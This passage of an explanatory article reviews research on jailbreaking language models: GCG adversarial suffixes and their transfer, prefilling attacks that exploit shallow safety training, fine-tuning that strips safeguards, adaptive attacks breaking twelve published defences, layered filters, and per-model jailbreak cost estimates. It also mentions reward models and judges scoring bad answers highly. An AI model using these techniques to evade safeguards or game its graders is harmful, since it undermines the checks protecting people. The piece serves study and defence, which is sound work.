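The paper's introduction summarizes these results as success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude. This omits the wide difference between the two GPT models and the result for the older Claude, on which the attack worked almost half the time. The PaLM 2 figures are also based on a lenient count, because the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied.

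These results are from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. The high success rate on GPT-3.5 may also have been partly luck. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was in effect a rough copy of the model under attack. Carlini calls it "an unintended ChatGPT Surrogate" in the slides of his talk. Zou and colleagues suggest testing this explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and using those copies to develop attacks.

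Transfer also worked only for the looser goal of getting a model to comply. Hayase and colleagues optimised suffixes to make one version of Vicuna produce exact harmful strings, but none worked on the other open models they tried, including a different size of Vicuna. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG still works on an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters when the attacker has its weights, but that transfer between different models and families "remains weak".

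### Does the stronger attack pass the test?

GCG bore out the conjecture, but Zou and colleagues do not report running it on the brute-force test, which its coauthors had proposed as a minimum a month earlier. Carlini's slides don't give a score for GCG either, since they show only two attacks on the test, before he introduces GCG. This hardly matters when GCG breaks a model, because the success itself shows that the model is vulnerable. But when GCG fails on a new model, the missing score makes it harder to tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak.

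The closest substitute is a 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. The models in it had hidden triggers, which are inputs that make a model write a particular malicious string. As *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, contestants received the models and the strings and had to work out the triggers. Since someone had planted the triggers, a solution was certain to exist. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the rates at which each method's inputs produced the target strings:

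| Method | Success at producing the target |
|---|---|
| GBDA | 5.6% |
| ARCA | 35.8% |
| GCG, one run | 6.8% |
| GCG, winning team | 98.7% |

Most of the inputs the winning team found differed from the planted triggers, but Carlini and colleagues' test would have accepted them because it accepts any input that works. In the calculation above, a failure by the version of GCG that scored 6.8% would leave the probability of a weakness at about 48%, while a failure by the version that scored 98.7% would leave it at about 1%. A model's resistance to GCG is therefore little evidence of robustness unless we know how well that version of the attack performs on problems with known solutions. The competition is only a rough guide to the chat setting, though, because training a trigger into a model may make the trigger easier to find.

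GCG does much worse when only the original input counts as a solution. Skapars and colleagues gave several methods the full set of probabilities for one output token and asked for the exact input, which was up to ten tokens long. GCG recovered 11.8% of the inputs and ARCA 10.1%, while the method Skapars and colleagues developed recovered 79.5%. *Claudini* (2026) compared methods on random target strings that some input was known to produce. GCG did better than ARCA, with an average loss of 4.43 against 7.11 across five open models, but it was still far from zero, the loss at which the model would be certain to write the string.

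The main finding of *Claudini* is that AI agents can build on more than 30 published attack algorithms to devise stronger ones. A model that resists every published attack may therefore still have weaknesses that a better search would find.

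## Why safety training is not robustness, and how defences have fared

Although their text attacks mostly failed, Carlini and colleagues drew a general conclusion about safety training. Current alignment techniques do not specifically account for optimised inputs, they wrote, so trying to eliminate the risks with those techniques "is unlikely to succeed". They do not set the argument out in steps, but it amounts to this:

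1. Safety training improves a model's behaviour on the kinds of input that appear in training.
2. Developers check harmlessness almost entirely with test cases that people have designed.
3. An adversary chooses the input, and looks for the worst one instead of a typical one.
4. Good behaviour on typical inputs does not limit how badly the model can behave on the worst one.

The last step is a matter of arithmetic. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a model answers input $x$ harmfully, $D$ the range of inputs that a developer samples, and $A$ everything an attacker could send. The developer lowers and measures an average, while the attacker looks for a maximum:

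$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_{x \in A} h(x)$$

The average can be tiny even when the maximum is 1. If one input in a million from $D$ produces a harmful answer, a developer who tests 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure. Inputs outside $D$, such as strings of tokens that nobody would write, do not affect the average.

A model that refuses direct requests for harmful help can still be highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One was a prompt that someone had shared on social media for the previous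 version of the model. It worked without changes and took about 15 minutes to use.

The other steps need some qualification. Safety training also changes behaviour on inputs it never sampled, which is why a model can refuse a request phrased in new words. But nothing guarantees how far this effect reaches, and the argument rests only on that weaker claim. It was fair to say in 2023 that evaluation relied on human-designed tests, but developers and outside testers now also run automated attacks in large numbers. A real adversary has limited time, money and skill, so he finds a bad input rather than the worst one. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that harmful inputs remain after safety training, which is enough to cast doubt on *eliminating* the risk, but it doesn't show how hard those inputs are to find.

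### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training fails so easily because it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with a refusal stays safe, but if something makes it skip the refusal, it continues much as the base model would.

The researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The safety-trained version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of the base model's answer and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, a Google model, the same words reduced the rate from 85.4% to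 1.0%.

So a few words can do most of what safety training does on these requests. To test whether safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the safety-trained and base models and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ has two factors, where $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest:

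$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only $p(h_1 \mid x)$, and ordinary methods provide little incentive to shrink the other factors. The example answers that people write for training don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

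An attacker can exploit this by prefilling the start of the model's answer. The safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40. With the harmful-prefix objective and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attacker uses the same weakness but has to find an input that makes the model write the opening itself. One of the three successful attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a prefill, so the weakness still exists.

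As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 "safety recovery examples", in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests so that the model would stay useful. The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack on Llama 2 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
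| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new training made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison, the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But GCG still worked almost one time in five, even though it optimizes for an agreeable opening, which the new training prepares the model to recover from. An attacker who knew about the training could optimize for something else.

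Fine-tuning can also bypass shallow safety training. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. The recovery examples did not prevent this. Penalising changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data. This penalty can protect a model that customers fine-tune through a company's service, but anyone with the weights can leave it out.

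Later work supports the diagnosis. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state registers harm more clearly as a harmful answer goes on, although the signal appears only when the researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The model therefore seems to have the information it needs to stop, but not to use it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's coauthors, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper training is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

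### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have proposed many defences since 2023, and most performed very well in the papers that introduced them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of the 12, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter text for attacks, or rely on a secret the attacker is assumed not to know. Nasr, Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both the 2023 and 2025 papers.

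The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose algorithms not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, chosen and tuned for each defence. These attacks repeatedly try some prompts, score the results, and use the scores to write better prompts. One version used gradients to do this, another used reinforcement learning, and a third used a language model to rewrite the most promising prompts. They also held an online competition where more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

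The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The best result mentioned for a defence came from a filter that limited the automated search to a 71% success rate. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human testers in all of them. That comparison favours the humans, because a case counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of people solved it.

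Carlini and colleagues were right to expect in 2023 that a better optimiser could break aligned text models, as GCG soon showed. They also hoped that stronger optimisation attacks would let researchers evaluate defences properly, as they had for image classifiers, but that has not happened yet. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based text attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, though their own gradient attack broke one defence 96% of the time. Part of the problem is the number of queries these attacks need. By their account, GCG takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token suffix.

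The main lesson is that a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because a defence can learn to stop only those attacks. In image research, one partial solution is to have a program search for new adversarial examples throughout training. This makes classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack the program searches for. Doing the same for chat models would require a fast and reliable text attack, which researchers still lack.

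These defences may still be useful in practice. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, gave the search access to each filter's confidence score. An outsider using a commercial chatbot has neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks, but that adding more of them does not solve the underlying problem.

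### Safeguards around the model

Developers of the leading commercial models no longer rely on safety training alone. In the FAR.AI technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) date the change to 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with a system called Constitutional Classifiers, and OpenAI added several layers of defence to ChatGPT Agent in July.

The layers they recommend work at different points:

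- An input filter reads the request, ideally along with the earlier conversation, and blocks it if it looks harmful.
- A reasoning monitor reads the working that a model writes before its answer, which may reveal a harmful plan even when the answer itself is in code.
- An activation monitor looks at the numbers inside the network while the model is writing, and can stop it before the harmful part appears.
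- An output filter reads the finished text.

With these layers in place, an attacker must do more than force a harmful opening. The input has to get past every filter, make the model comply, and produce an answer that the filters miss but a person can still use. This is harder, but the layers are neural networks too, and one attack may fool several of them. The layers also protect only models that run on the developer's computers. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without any filters, and the developer can't fix that copy afterwards.

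### What it costs to break a model

People have been able to jailbreak nearly every model. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI researcher says that the team has broken every model it has tried to test, but that there has still been real progress. He credits this to effort and investment, not to models getting smarter.

Timm and colleagues therefore estimated how much it would cost to break each model. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, largely from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. In June and July 2026, they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. A combination counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

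| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, the cost estimate shows the difference between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and doesn't make the other two models look unbreakable. Finding no jailbreak in 1,000 tries shows only that jailbreaks are rare among combinations of this kind. Given how rare they must be, a random search would probably cost at least $14,000. FAR.AI stresses in its launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that the figures assume an attacker who already has its software, and are not market prices.

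An expert would also usually need only one or two tries, because 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against human labels and found that the judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts, so the count probably leaves out some successes. They did not check whether the dangerous advice was correct.

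The leaderboard does not test the attacks in the 2023 paper. It includes attacks that turn a written request into a picture of the text, but excludes any method that searches step by step against the target model, such as GCG or optimising an image's pixels. This helps to explain why optimised images succeeded in over 40% of attempts on GPT-5.6 in another study that autumn, although GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted every attack on the leaderboard in July. The image study also counted each request separately and included milder topics such as financial advice, while the leaderboard required one attack to work on most requests in an area where developers have concentrated their safeguards.

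Newer models have come out since July. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it is 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 1.4% on chemical weapons. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success on chemical weapons after about 12 attempts with Gemini 4 Neon and about 50 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

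Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be practically 100%, so some cases must be much harder to break than others. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the setting.

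Two further proposals cover what these numbers don't measure. A model could score perfectly on any jailbreak test by refusing everything, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a plan by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

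### Does a jailbreak show that a model is misaligned?

Carlini and colleagues connect jailbreaks to the broader debate about alignment by warning that even one successful attack on a very capable system could be disastrous.

The connection is worth taking seriously. Developers hope to predict from tests how a system will behave when the stakes are high, but jailbreaks show that a model can pass such tests and still behave very differently on inputs that the tests missed. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that safety training can teach a model to refuse while leaving most of the base model's harmful behaviour in place. A powerful system that acts on its own would also meet far more situations than anyone could test, including hostile ones in which people plant text for it to read. A mistake might be impossible to undo.

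A jailbroken model is usually doing what its user wants. The harmful aim is the user's, and the model's compliance doesn't show that it has aims of its own, just as an honest employee can fall for a confidence trick without being disloyal. A model that no user could trick might still have bad goals. Most jailbreaks also depend on someone looking for them, and a system may never encounter one by accident.

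In a related argument, FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that a main system that is aligned but exploitable need not be dangerous, because it does not search for ways to cause harm. FAR.AI was more worried about exploitable helper models, which developers use to train or audit the main system. For example, if a reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training may find and reinforce those answers even without a malicious user.

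Both sides can accept that a jailbreak is weak evidence about a model's goals. They differ over how often a dangerous failure needs a human attacker, which depends on what the system can do and who can access it. For a chatbot that only writes text, misuse is the more direct concern. Some evidence already supports the worry about helper models. Nasr and colleagues found that the automated judges researchers use to score answers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that an attack can get a high score from a judge without achieving its real goal.
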